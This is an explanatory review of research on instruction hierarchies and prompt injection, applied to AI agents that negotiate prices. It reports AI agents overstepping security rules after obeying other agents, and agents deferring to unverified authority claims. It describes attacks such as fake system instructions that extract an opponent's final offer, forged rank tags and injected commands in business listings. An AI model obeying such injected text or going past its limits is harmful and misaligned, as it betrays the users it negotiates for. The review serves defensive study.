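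One training set has 7,192 examples built from an existing dataset. Claude rewrote half of the user requests so that they conflicted with the system message. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted passages. The user originally asked for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal, and the rewritten request adds that the answer should have no special formatting. A good answer gives the meal plan and still includes the highlights.

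The test was IHEval, a benchmark of conflicts between roles. With reasoning and the extra system message, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, got 46.5% of the conflicts right before training and 63.5% after. It got 45.3% when trained with reasoning switched off and 54.0% when trained only on examples without conflicts, so training with reasoning and training on conflicts both seem to matter.

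A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed the training much less. It scored 42.9% without reasoning, 71.1% with reasoning, and 91.0% with both reasoning and a system-message instruction to consider the ranking. Training added only 1.5 points to that. Two years earlier, describing the ranking to GPT-3.5 Turbo had been a poor substitute for training, so newer models seem able to act on such a description in a way that older ones couldn't.

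Zheng and colleagues trained models with two ranks, system and user, so their method as tested has no rank for a counterparty. They sketch an extension that adds tools as a third rank. On the parts of IHEval closest to a negotiation, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.6% to 84.5% for multi-turn conversations, but only from 33.3% to 38.7% for conflicts involving tool messages.

A model can also reason correctly about its instructions and still reply wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh identify three points where a model can fail: it may miss a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but not follow the ranking. In one of their examples, the model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code. It then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode, as the user had asked, and included the access code.

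They also put harmless exchanges between the two conflicting instructions, and the models generally broke the ranking more often as the gap grew. The most extreme case was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, which was instructed to answer only in English. When a user later asked for French, it kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. This is worrying for price negotiations, where the user sets a price floor at the start and a dozen messages may follow.

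### Where would the counterparty rank?

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model on five levels. Numbered from the top, these are:

- 0: the platform's policies;
- 1: the developer's system prompt;
- 2: settings for the individual user;
- 3: the user's message;
- 4: data and tool outputs.

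Five levels make ten pairs that can conflict. The training uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which shows the model a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and makes the good one relatively more likely. In this case the good reply follows the higher level and the bad one follows the lower. Standard DPO treats every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger add a margin, δ, that depends on which levels are in conflict:

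loss = −log σ(β·Δ − δ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Δ is the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the good reply over the bad one, and β is a constant, here 0.1. A larger δ means that the model must separate the two replies further before the loss becomes small. If level *i* should win and level *j* should lose, the better of their two formulas sets

δ = 0.3 × (*j* − *i*) × (4 − *i*).

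When a tool output conflicts with the platform's policies, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. When it conflicts with the user's message, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, the smallest of the ten margins. This ordering makes sense if the worst outcome is a breach of platform policy. But in a negotiation, the typical conflict is between the user's message and a tool output, because the user states the floor and the buyer's text comes in through a tool.

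A developer might do better to copy the floor into the system prompt, which raises the margin to 2.7. After training, the model followed the higher level 71.9% of the time when the two levels were adjacent and 94.0% of the time when they were three apart. The margins can't fully explain this difference, because standard DPO produced a similar pattern, and conflicts between distant levels are probably just easier to resolve.

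Average adherence across the ten pairs rose from 24.5% to 83.8%. This overstates the effect of training, because the untrained model had never seen the new markers that separate the levels and gave an empty reply to about half of the prompts. On plain-text versions of the same conflicts, adherence rose from 66.0% to 79.3%. Standard DPO reached 81.4% on the marked prompts, so the margins added only 2.4 points. They helped more with over-refusal, which was 5.7% with margins and 12.0% with standard DPO.

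These results all come from a single training run per method on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Preference training works better on some models than others. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which tests a related method, a conflicting instruction cut Qwen3-4B's score at identifying languages from 95.8% to 4.5%, and training brought it back to 70.7%. Llama3.1-8B fell from 100% to 0.6% and recovered only to 15.2%.

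In the five-level scheme, a buyer's message shares the bottom level with all other tool output, including the marketplace's own notices. The agent couldn't tell from the level alone that a marketplace notice about local prices deserves more trust than the buyer's claims about them. Bolliger and Jäger's design also explicitly excludes agents that communicate with other agents.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would let the developer give the counterparty its own level. Software wraps each instruction in a numbered tag, and the model uses the numbers to rank the instructions. The developer sets the numbers when the agent runs, so the user could be 1, the marketplace 2 and the buyer 3, and a second buyer could be added without retraining.

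Zhang and colleagues designed a way of writing prompts and a benchmark, but they didn't train a model to use this kind of prompt. They tested existing models on 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with only two levels. The scoring is strict, since a model fails a task if it breaks any instruction that should win, and newer models may do better. But some of the errors suggest that the models weren't really using the ranking. In a version of the test where instructions with larger numbers win, changing the numbers slightly without changing their order flipped the result between pass and fail on at least 8% of tasks for five of the six models.

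The tags are also text, so a buyer could write one with a high rank into a message. The researchers left such forgeries for later work. An application could strip tags from incoming messages, but the model would still have to ignore a buyer's claim to a high rank in ordinary words.

Even a perfectly enforced bottom rank wouldn't stop the model from following "accept $61" when that instruction is compatible with higher-ranked ones. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to "follow as many instructions as possible", and the model in the five-level scheme follows two instructions if they are compatible. Both approaches therefore share the flaw in the IH-Challenge ranking rule.

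### A poor deal isn't a failure

In IH-Challenge's tasks, a model must keep a password secret, avoid emoji or leave out competitors' names, and it fails if a lower-ranked message gets it to do otherwise. None of the tasks involve bargaining. The same kind of grader could enforce the $60 floor, but it would still pass a poor deal above $60.

The tests have the same gap. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) sorts conflicts into seven categories: format, semantic boundaries, fidelity to content, disclosure, task integrity, capability authorisation, and parameter authorisation. A price floor would presumably fall under parameter authorisation, but none of the categories covers how good a price the agent gets above the floor.

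Researchers are still finding kinds of conflict that the training sets lack. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in HieraSuite, a similar set from NVIDIA, so they made 9,544 by pairing instructions that each call for processing the other. For example, the system message instructs the model to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message instructs it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model learns to treat the lower-ranked message as text to process, regardless of its content.

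These examples look nothing like normal use, yet training on them helped models on realistic tests. Chen and colleagues divide a model's performance when instructions conflict by its performance when they don't. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

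Treating the buyer's message as data is close to what a negotiating agent should do. But swapping upper and lower case doesn't require the model to judge what a message means. An agent that has learned to process "accept $61" as data still has to decide whether $61 is a good offer.

A training set could include simulated bargaining, in which the researcher sets both reservation prices and a program can calculate the user's surplus exactly. But bargaining is hard, which breaks the principle of keeping tasks easy. A low price might mean that the label "community swap" influenced the agent, or only that the agent haggled badly. Running each negotiation with and without the label would separate the two explanations, but only with many repeats. The reward would also have to depend on the user's mandate, or training could produce the fixed agent that holds out for $70 whatever its user wants.

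Existing training may partly carry over to negotiations. GPT-5-Mini-R was never trained on safety policies, but when its system message included one, its rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% for the original model. I expect the training to carry over best to the buyer's invented rule about the first cash offer, because that rule conflicts directly with the user's instructions. The false report that the user has agreed to $55 is harder to handle, because it appears to carry the user's authority. Chen and colleagues describe a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of those agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages. The label "community swap" is even less like the training tasks, because it contains no instruction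 to rank.

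## Do models go by the source of a text or by how it sounds?

Training a model to rank its sources helps only if the model can identify which source a sentence came from. The two clues are the tag that the software puts around the text and the way the text is written. A buyer usually can't change the tag but fully controls the wording.

### Where the buyer's words go

The simplest way to build a negotiating agent is with a template. Before each turn, the program fills in the user's goals, the price floor, the conversation so far and the latest offer, and sends all of it to the model as one message. The user's $60 floor and the buyer's invented rule about the first cash offer carry the same role tag, so even a model that ranked roles perfectly couldn't separate them by role. It would have to rely on headings inside the message, which a buyer can also write.

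Some research set-ups separate the offer from the message that comes with it. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the agent a price and a written message from a simulated opponent in each round. The tone of the message never changes the price the simulator has committed to. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) have two agents bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, and each turn includes a proposed deal in a fixed format. A number in a separate field can't be mistaken for an instruction, so a developer could deliver the buyer's $55 that way and treat the accompanying message with more suspicion. The agent would still need the message, because it contains the remark about the worn brake pads.

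In some runs, Cosentino and colleagues also put a ranked list of the other side's priorities in the agent's prompt. The researchers wrote the list, so it was accurate, but a real counterparty could send a false list that looked just like it. In a single-message layout, the agent could judge who wrote the list only by its wording. The final deals also followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed the agents' own priorities, which suggests that text can influence a deal without instructing the agent.

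### Reading the role from inside the model

A developer can give the buyer's words their own tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much such tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reply and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to guess the role. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could tell the roles apart only by the tags' effect on the activations.

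Next they ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the probability of "user" was only 2%. The wording alone produced the internal state that the tag normally produces, even when the tag contradicted it.

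The comparison closest to a negotiation used text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. Across four models, the probe assigned "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" a probability below 20%. A statement about who wrote the text also shifted the probe's probabilities, as did the text's position in the prompt.

The probe's readings also predicted the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most. This correlation alone can't prove that misread roles cause the leaks, since some kinds of wording might make both more likely.

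Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's own injection test to 100%, which seems to conflict with the findings above. One explanation, suggested by Ye and colleagues, is that a model can resist an attack either because it identifies the true source or because the attack resembles ones from its training. They think current defences rely mostly on resemblance. If so, a model could score very well on tests that involve requests for passwords and still be easily misled when haggling over a bicycle, because a buyer's message looks nothing like a familiar attack.

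### Wrapping the text in a tool call

OpenAI's rules give tool output no authority, so a developer might try to stop a model from obeying untrusted text by presenting it as the output of a made-up tool. A small experiment in 2026 tested this idea on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models acted as judges, marking maths answers right or wrong, scoring replies from 1 to 10, or picking the better of two replies, and the text they judged contained attempts to manipulate the verdict. Three attacking models each ran six searches for effective text against each prompt layout, with seven rounds of revision per search.

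The mock tool calls did not help in general. In the maths task they usually made the attacks more successful, and Gemma 4 was the only model for which they tended to make them less successful. In the other two tasks the effects were smaller and varied by model.

A warning in the system message sometimes worked much better. On the maths task with GPT-5.4, a fairly strong attack (at the 75th percentile of the searches) succeeded 97% of the time when the text was in a tool call, and 86% when the developer added a warning to that layout. It never succeeded when the text was in the user role and the warning was in the system message. The warning didn't help every model on every task, however. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before it answered removed the disadvantage of the tool call, although 27% of the attacks still worked.

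One plausible reason for the result is that tools usually return correct information during training. A search engine or a calculator is often more accurate than the user. A model may therefore learn to believe text with a tool tag, even as it learns not to obey it. That would leave the agent vulnerable to the buyer's false report that the user has agreed to $55, because the agent only has to believe the report for it to work.

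### A CEO against an intern

The wording of a text can also imply that it has authority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. Six models from 2024 obeyed the system message in only 7% to 47% of responses, although they followed the same instructions 80% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict.

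The researchers then moved the two conflicting instructions into a single user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. This setup resembles the template layout, which puts the user's words and the buyer's in the same tag.

In the version published in 2026, Geng and colleagues report a *priority adherence ratio*:

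PAR = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

R₁ is the share of responses that satisfy only the instruction that should take priority, and R₂ is the share that satisfy only the conflicting instruction. In the social tests, the instruction that "should" take priority is the one from the CEO, *Nature* or the majority.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
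| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more than role tags do. The social scores are higher in every row, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Each instruction came from each source equally often, so a model that ignored the sources would score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, the CEO's rank hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B's choices, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only the majority's view clearly shifted all three models in the expected direction.

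Qwen's 14.4% for the system message is further from 50% than any of its social scores. The placement of the instructions therefore had a large effect, but in the wrong direction. Qwen followed the user's message about six times as often as the system message. The user's message also contained the task, which may have made the model more likely to follow the instruction beside it.

The experiment shows that a majority view can determine which of two instructions in the same message a model follows, and a buyer can easily claim that most sellers on the site accept the first offer. It can't show that a buyer who claimed to be a chief executive would override a developer, because it never tested a claimed rank against a system instruction.

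Stating plainly which instruction had priority worked better than relying on the system role. Geng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the right instruction 76.8% of the time, up from 20.3%, when the prompt numbered the two instructions and gave the first one priority. Putting the statement in the user message worked about as well, at 77.7%.

### A conflict noticed and then lost

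Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kinds of conflict, using an expanded set of 120,000 prompts. In one analysis, Zeng estimated how strongly each instruction's words pushed the model towards the first token of its answer. Zeng counted the conflict as detected if one instruction pushed towards that token and the other pushed away from it.

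The model registered a conflict in 25.6% of the system–user cases but in only 16.4% of the majority–minority cases. Yet the system instruction prevailed in only 10.9% of the detected system–user conflicts, while the majority's instruction prevailed in 71.7% of the detected majority–minority conflicts. The analysis covers one small model and only the first token of each answer, but it suggests that teaching a model to detect conflicts wouldn't be enough to make it follow the system message.

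Zeng also tried to make the system message as persuasive as a majority. Zeng took the average difference between the model's activations in the two kinds of conflict and added it while the model answered a question about China's capital. One role asked for fewer than five words and the other for more than thirty. The answers got shorter regardless of which role had asked for the short answer. Zeng interprets this as a general boost to instruction-following that ignores roles. But the change may just shorten answers, and testing one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

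### A physician's wrong answer

A buyer can claim expertise without giving the model any instructions. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested how such claims affect a model's answers about facts it already knows. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a wrong option was correct. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

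The models switched away from correct answers more often when the hint came from someone of higher rank. On questions they had previously got right, accuracy after the physician's hint was 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. A physician is more likely to be right than a student, so some deference is reasonable, but the prompt offered no proof of the title and no argument for the answer.

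Joswin and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' activations on prompts without a hint. On the questions where Gemma-2-9B changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers. Random guessing would score 25%, so the probes were mostly reading the physician's answer. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge.

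That conclusion seems too strong. A probe trained without hints may fail because the hint moves the information somewhere the probe doesn't read, and only a probe trained on prompts with hints could rule this out. One of their own examples also suggests otherwise. Gemma worked out the right set of urine values for a patient with diabetes, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted its reasoning. The knowledge survived, at least in that case, and the agent's problem would be failing to act on it.

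### Rank that the developer assigns

In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) found much less response to credentials. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano each rated the sentiment of a film review, saw the other's rating and could then change their own. Barkett counted how often each copy moved towards its partner's rating. In a pilot that gave the copies different credentials, these rates differed by six percentage points (*p* = .23), which could easily have been chance.

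Barkett then used explicit ranks. The prompts made one copy a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. The junior moved towards its partner in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When both had equal status, the figures were 44% and 43%, so the ranks made the junior more likely to move and the senior less likely.

These results don't conflict with the CEO experiment, because Barkett assigned the ranks in the system prompt, which is a trusted source. The ranks amounted to an instruction about whose opinion to weigh more, and developers want models to be steerable by such instructions. A buyer who claims seniority in a chat message doesn't give the agent the same reason to defer.

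The disagreement over credentials is more real. Barkett infers that models respond mainly to procedural instructions and much less to social signals. But the physicians in Joswin and colleagues' prompts changed most of the answers without giving any instructions. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, since choosing an exam answer is unlike adjusting a rating. The pilot's six points also don't prove that credentials have no effect. A developer would be wise to test claimed credentials on the model and the kind of judgement that the agent will use.

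### The step at which reasoning fails

Researchers can inspect the reasoning that some newer models write before they answer. Kariyappa and Suh divide failures into missing an instruction, ranking it wrongly and not acting on the ranking. They had an evaluator model read the reasoning and mark the first step that went wrong. The written reasoning may not include everything the model computed, which would make the diagnosis less reliable.

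The models failed at different steps. On conflicts over formatting and similar rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together. As more harmless conversation separated them, it increasingly failed to mention the system instruction. Gemma-4-31B-IT showed the same shift but had fewer failures overall. With protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision in its reasoning and then went against it in the reply.

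A model may still be able to spot the conflict if someone asks. In the test where Gemma's obedience to an English-only rule fell to zero, it could say with nearly perfect accuracy whether the latest message conflicted with the rule. Kariyappa and Suh built two repairs on this finding, neither of which requires training:

- An *input monitor* runs a second copy of the model alongside the first. It checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and if it does, the main copy starts again with a warning.
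- An *output monitor* waits for a draft reply, checks it for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

The output monitor cut rule-following failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It can catch errors that appear only in the reply, but it added 48% to the median response time, compared with 17% for the input monitor. The gains were smaller against attackers who revised their messages after each failed attempt. For GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%.

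In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the input monitor had warned the model about the conflict, and the model complied with the attack anyway. A general reminder about the hierarchy was less reliable than either monitor and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse in some tests.

In the bicycle sale, either monitor should catch an acceptance of $55 but would probably let one of $61 through, since it doesn't violate the floor. A developer could have the output monitor check something else, such as whether the draft gives up money for a reason the user would accept. That check requires judgement about bargaining, and Kariyappa and Suh's results don't show how well a model would perform it.

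### Turning down the buyer's volume

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, change the model's computation directly. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that combine information from earlier tokens. Each head stores a list of numbers, called a value vector, for every token in the prompt. When the model produces its next token, the head adds these vectors up, weighted by how much attention it pays to each:

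output = Σ αₜvₜ, where αₜ is the attention to token *t* and vₜ is its value vector.

The method, V-Steer, first runs the model over the prompt once to find attention heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the next token than the higher-ranked one. In those heads, it multiplies the higher-ranked instruction's value vectors by a number above one and the lower-ranked instruction's by a number below one. The model then generates its answer using the edited vectors, at almost its normal speed.

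On the simple conflicts from *Control Illusion*, obedience to the system message rose from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The highest rate was 92.0%, for Llama-3.1-70B when both messages repeated the task. Adding a sentence that told the model it must always follow the system instruction had produced rates of only 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 31.7% for Llama-3.1-70B.

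V-Steer also worked against social cues. Llama-3.1-8B followed the majority's instruction in 44.3% of responses before the edit and 13.0% after it. Zeng and colleagues had weakened the majority's instruction and strengthened the minority's, so the edit favored the minority instead of making the model ignore which side was larger. A neutral model would have given the two instructions about the same weight.

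The method is attractive for negotiation because the software decides which words to weaken. The software inserts the buyer's message into the model's input, so it can track where the message begins and ends, and the buyer can't move those boundaries by sounding official. But V-Steer would weaken everything inside them. The experiments used instructions that contradict each other, so losing one of them did no harm. In the bicycle sale, the same edit might make the agent less responsive to the worn brake pads as well as to the false rule. V-Steer also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

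### A buyer who claims rank or sounds like the developer

If the buyer claims to manage the marketplace and orders the agent to accept $55, the command breaks the user's floor, so hierarchy training and conflict monitors have a good chance of catching it. They are more likely to catch it if the buyer's words are in a separate message and the system message says plainly that nothing in the buyer's message can change the mandate. Repeating the floor late in a long conversation would probably help too, since several models lost track of early instructions.

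Now suppose the buyer claims to be a professional bicycle appraiser and says this one is worth $62. The buyer has given no order, and $62 is above the floor, so there is no conflict to detect. The medical experiment suggests that a model might drop a sound estimate of $75 because of an unverified title. Such a title deserves as little weight as the hardship story, unlike a list of recent sales, which the agent could check.

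A buyer can also write like the developer, using numbered policies and an impersonal tone, without claiming any authority. The clearest probe results are for text that sounds like a user or like the model's own reasoning, but text that sounds like a developer may well have a similar effect. If so, a separate tag would give less protection than its place in the hierarchy suggests.

A developer can test this by varying the source and the style separately. For example, the developer could place a rule against mentioning other offers, which is legitimate if the developer sets it, in the developer's message and then in the buyer's, using official language once and casual language once in each. In a hypothetical result, the agent obeys the developer 95% of the time in either style, but obeys the buyer 10% of the time in casual language and 60% in official language. In a test with only casual buyers,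 the agent would look safe because only the 10% rate would appear.

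## What happens when a counterparty slips commands into a negotiation?

Two large experiments have let counterparties write commands to AI agents. In a public competition led from MIT, entrants wrote the commands to try to win. In a simulated marketplace at Microsoft, the researchers wrote them.

### The MIT competition

The competition, which Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, ran online in February 2025. Each entrant wrote one prompt, and a language model followed it to negotiate without further human help. Entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

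Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for example once as the chair's buyer and once as its seller. That made 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations for each scenario in the final, and 180,098 over the whole competition. The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value both sides created together when there were several terms to trade, the impression they left on their counterparts, and the number of messages they needed. In the chair sale, value claimed equals surplus, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

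All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Differences in score therefore came from the prompts, but the results are weak evidence about stronger models. The organisers put each agent's role, scenario and prompt into a single system message, where they also told the model to behave as if it had never learned anything about negotiation. This made the agents follow their entrants' prompts more closely, but it may also have made them less cautious about an opponent's questions.

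### The agent that asked for its opponent's last offer

The best-known injection came from an agent called Inject+Voss. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it sent what looked like a system instruction asking the other agent to disclose its offers down to the final one, and falsely promised not to see the answer. The agent's creator, Pungas, reports in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that opposing agents disclosed their priorities and then tended to stick to what they had disclosed.

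One published negotiation over the chair shows the effect. The seller, Inject+Voss, could sell the chair back to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar chair elsewhere for $120, so they had $80 of surplus to divide. The buyer's agent opened at $100. When the seller asked for its other offers, the buyer's agent listed $110 and then $120 as its last. The seller accepted $120 at once and got the whole $80. For comparison, the most successful agent in the chair scenario averaged $49 per negotiation.

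The buyer's agent stayed within its limit, since $120 was exactly what the alternative cost. It also didn't clearly disobey its principal. An agent told to get a good price has no explicit reason to refuse a request for a list of offers, and the ranking rule in IH-Challenge, read literally, would make it comply with any request consistent with its higher-ranked instructions. At least one entrant told an agent never to reveal its outside option or reservation price. With that instruction in the system message, the same request creates the kind of conflict that hierarchy training covers.

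Even when GPT-4o-mini followed only one of two contradictory instructions in Geng and colleagues' tests, it followed the system message slightly less than half the time. A human buyer would probably have found the seller's request absurd. Walsh attributes this difference to the way language models are designed to follow instructions.

By the organisers' count, Inject+Voss came second in value claimed, while Pungas reports that it came first. Injection may not account for all of that success, because the agent also pushed back on offers with a negotiation coach's stock question and was very slow to accept one. The competition shows that a simple version of injection could work very well against agents built on this model, but not how common injection was among the entrants or how much it gained on average, because the organisers didn't study such AI-specific tactics systematically.

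The tactic left a poor impression on counterparts in the competition. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on this measure, which pulled down its overall position. But a buyer who will never meet the seller again has little reason to care about the impression it leaves. The competition tested only single encounters, so it couldn't show whether a reputation for such tricks would eventually drive other agents away.

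The overall winner, NegoMate, planned each negotiation in writing before making an offer, and its prompt included safeguards to keep the plan from the other side. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and left the second-best impression, so an agent can evidently keep its strategy private and still be pleasant to deal with. It is unclear how much the safeguards contributed, because the prompt also included the instructions to prepare.

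### What disclosure costs

Knowing an opponent's priorities is valuable even when price isn't the only thing being negotiated. Suppose the user selling the bicycle also has a lock worth $4 to the user and $12 to the buyer. The user would sell the bicycle alone for $60 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $80 for it. With the lock included, the user needs at least $64 and the buyer would pay up to $92, so the surplus grows from $20 to $28.

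If neither side knows the other's figures, they might agree on $70 for the bicycle and then $8 for the lock. If the agent discloses that the lock is worth only $4 to the user, the buyer has no reason to offer $8 and offers $5. If the agent also discloses the $60 floor, the buyer can offer $65 for everything.

| What the buyer has learned | Price with the lock | User's surplus | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
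| Nothing | $78 | $14 | $14 |
| The lock is worth $4 to the user | $75 | $11 | $17 |
| That, and the $60 floor | $65 | $1 | $27 |

The surplus is $28 in every row, so disclosure only moves money from the user to the buyer.

Saying nothing would also be a mistake, because if the agent never mentioned the lock, the two sides would probably trade only the bicycle and miss $8 of surplus. In the competition, agents that asked more questions tended to reach more deals and earn more, although this is only a correlation. The agent should therefore say that the lock is available, and perhaps ask what it is worth to the buyer, while keeping the user's figures private.

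Disclosure also does more damage when an agent treats what it has disclosed as a promise. An agent that has revealed its $60 floor can still ask for $75, and a buyer who would pay $92 for the bicycle and lock is better off accepting than leaving. The agents that Pungas describes stuck to their disclosed positions and gave up this advantage.

### Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a market with AI agents on both sides. An assistant agent acts for a customer who wants, say, a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. One version of the market had restaurants and another had building contractors, and both used invented customers and businesses.

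The customer's utility from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of getting everything requested, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If they cost $20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives the customer $40 − $18 = $22. A restaurant at the same price that lacks the outdoor seating leaves the customer $18 worse off. An agent that lets itself be steered to the wrong business can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

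To test manipulation, the researchers put misleading text into a business's description, where customers' agents would read it. They compared an honest description with five kinds of manipulation:

- fake awards and certificates;
- fake reviews and claims of popularity;
- warnings that competitors were unsafe;
- a basic injection, which told agents to choose this business;
- a strong injection, which added an invented emergency and accused competitors of crimes and health violations.

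The strong injection combined a command with false evidence. To resist it, an agent had to refuse the restaurant's command and doubt what the restaurant wrote about everyone else.

The results varied greatly by model:

| Model | Fake credentials, reviews and warnings | Injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
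| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear effect, especially from credentials and reviews | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Clear effect, especially from credentials and reviews | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

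The entry for GPT-4.1 is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues list it among the resistant models, but a chart caption in the accompanying web summary, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summary also credits Sonnet 4 with resisting every attack, although its chart and the paper both show Sonnet 4.5.

Counting diverted payments can make an agent look resistant to manipulation when it just fails to pay anyone. Qwen3-14B often stopped before paying, so manipulative and honest businesses alike received almost nothing from it. A test of resistance therefore needs to check that the agent can do its job. The count also doesn't measure how much customers lost. A diverted payment does little harm if the manipulative business sells the right food at a fair price.

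### What the newer models' resistance shows

The descriptions that sent all of GPT-4o's payments to the manipulator had little effect on Sonnet 4.5. A business can no longer count on capturing every customer by writing a command into its description, at least when the customer uses one of the better models. The result also fits the evidence that training on conflicts between instructions works.

The cause of these failures is harder to identify. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* describes the vulnerable models as smaller ones. That fits GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, both small and released only months before the test. But GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship in 2024, and its age may matter more than its size. The models also come from different companies with different training methods, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size, age and training. People choosing a model can't assume an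 agent is safe just because the model is recent. The small models that failed are the kind many applications use to save money.

The commands in Microsoft's test were also relatively easy to recognise as illegitimate. A customer asks for the cheapest restaurant that meets certain requirements, and one restaurant's description contains an order to ignore the request and pick that restaurant. The order conflicts with the customer's instruction, and most hierarchy training also uses conflicting instructions. Inject+Voss's request, however, didn't openly conflict with its opponent's mandate. Sonnet 4.5's record in the marketplace therefore can't show whether it would keep a user's floor private when a polite buyer asked for its best offer "just for the record". A direct test would repeat the chair sale with newer models, with and without an instruction to keep limits secret, and compare the surplus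 each agent kept.

A business could also improve its chances of selling to Sonnet 4.5 without an injection, by replying first. Depending on the market, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal up to 100% of the time. Every model that completed purchases strongly favoured the first proposal, and Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but an agent that doesn't wait for them can't compare them.

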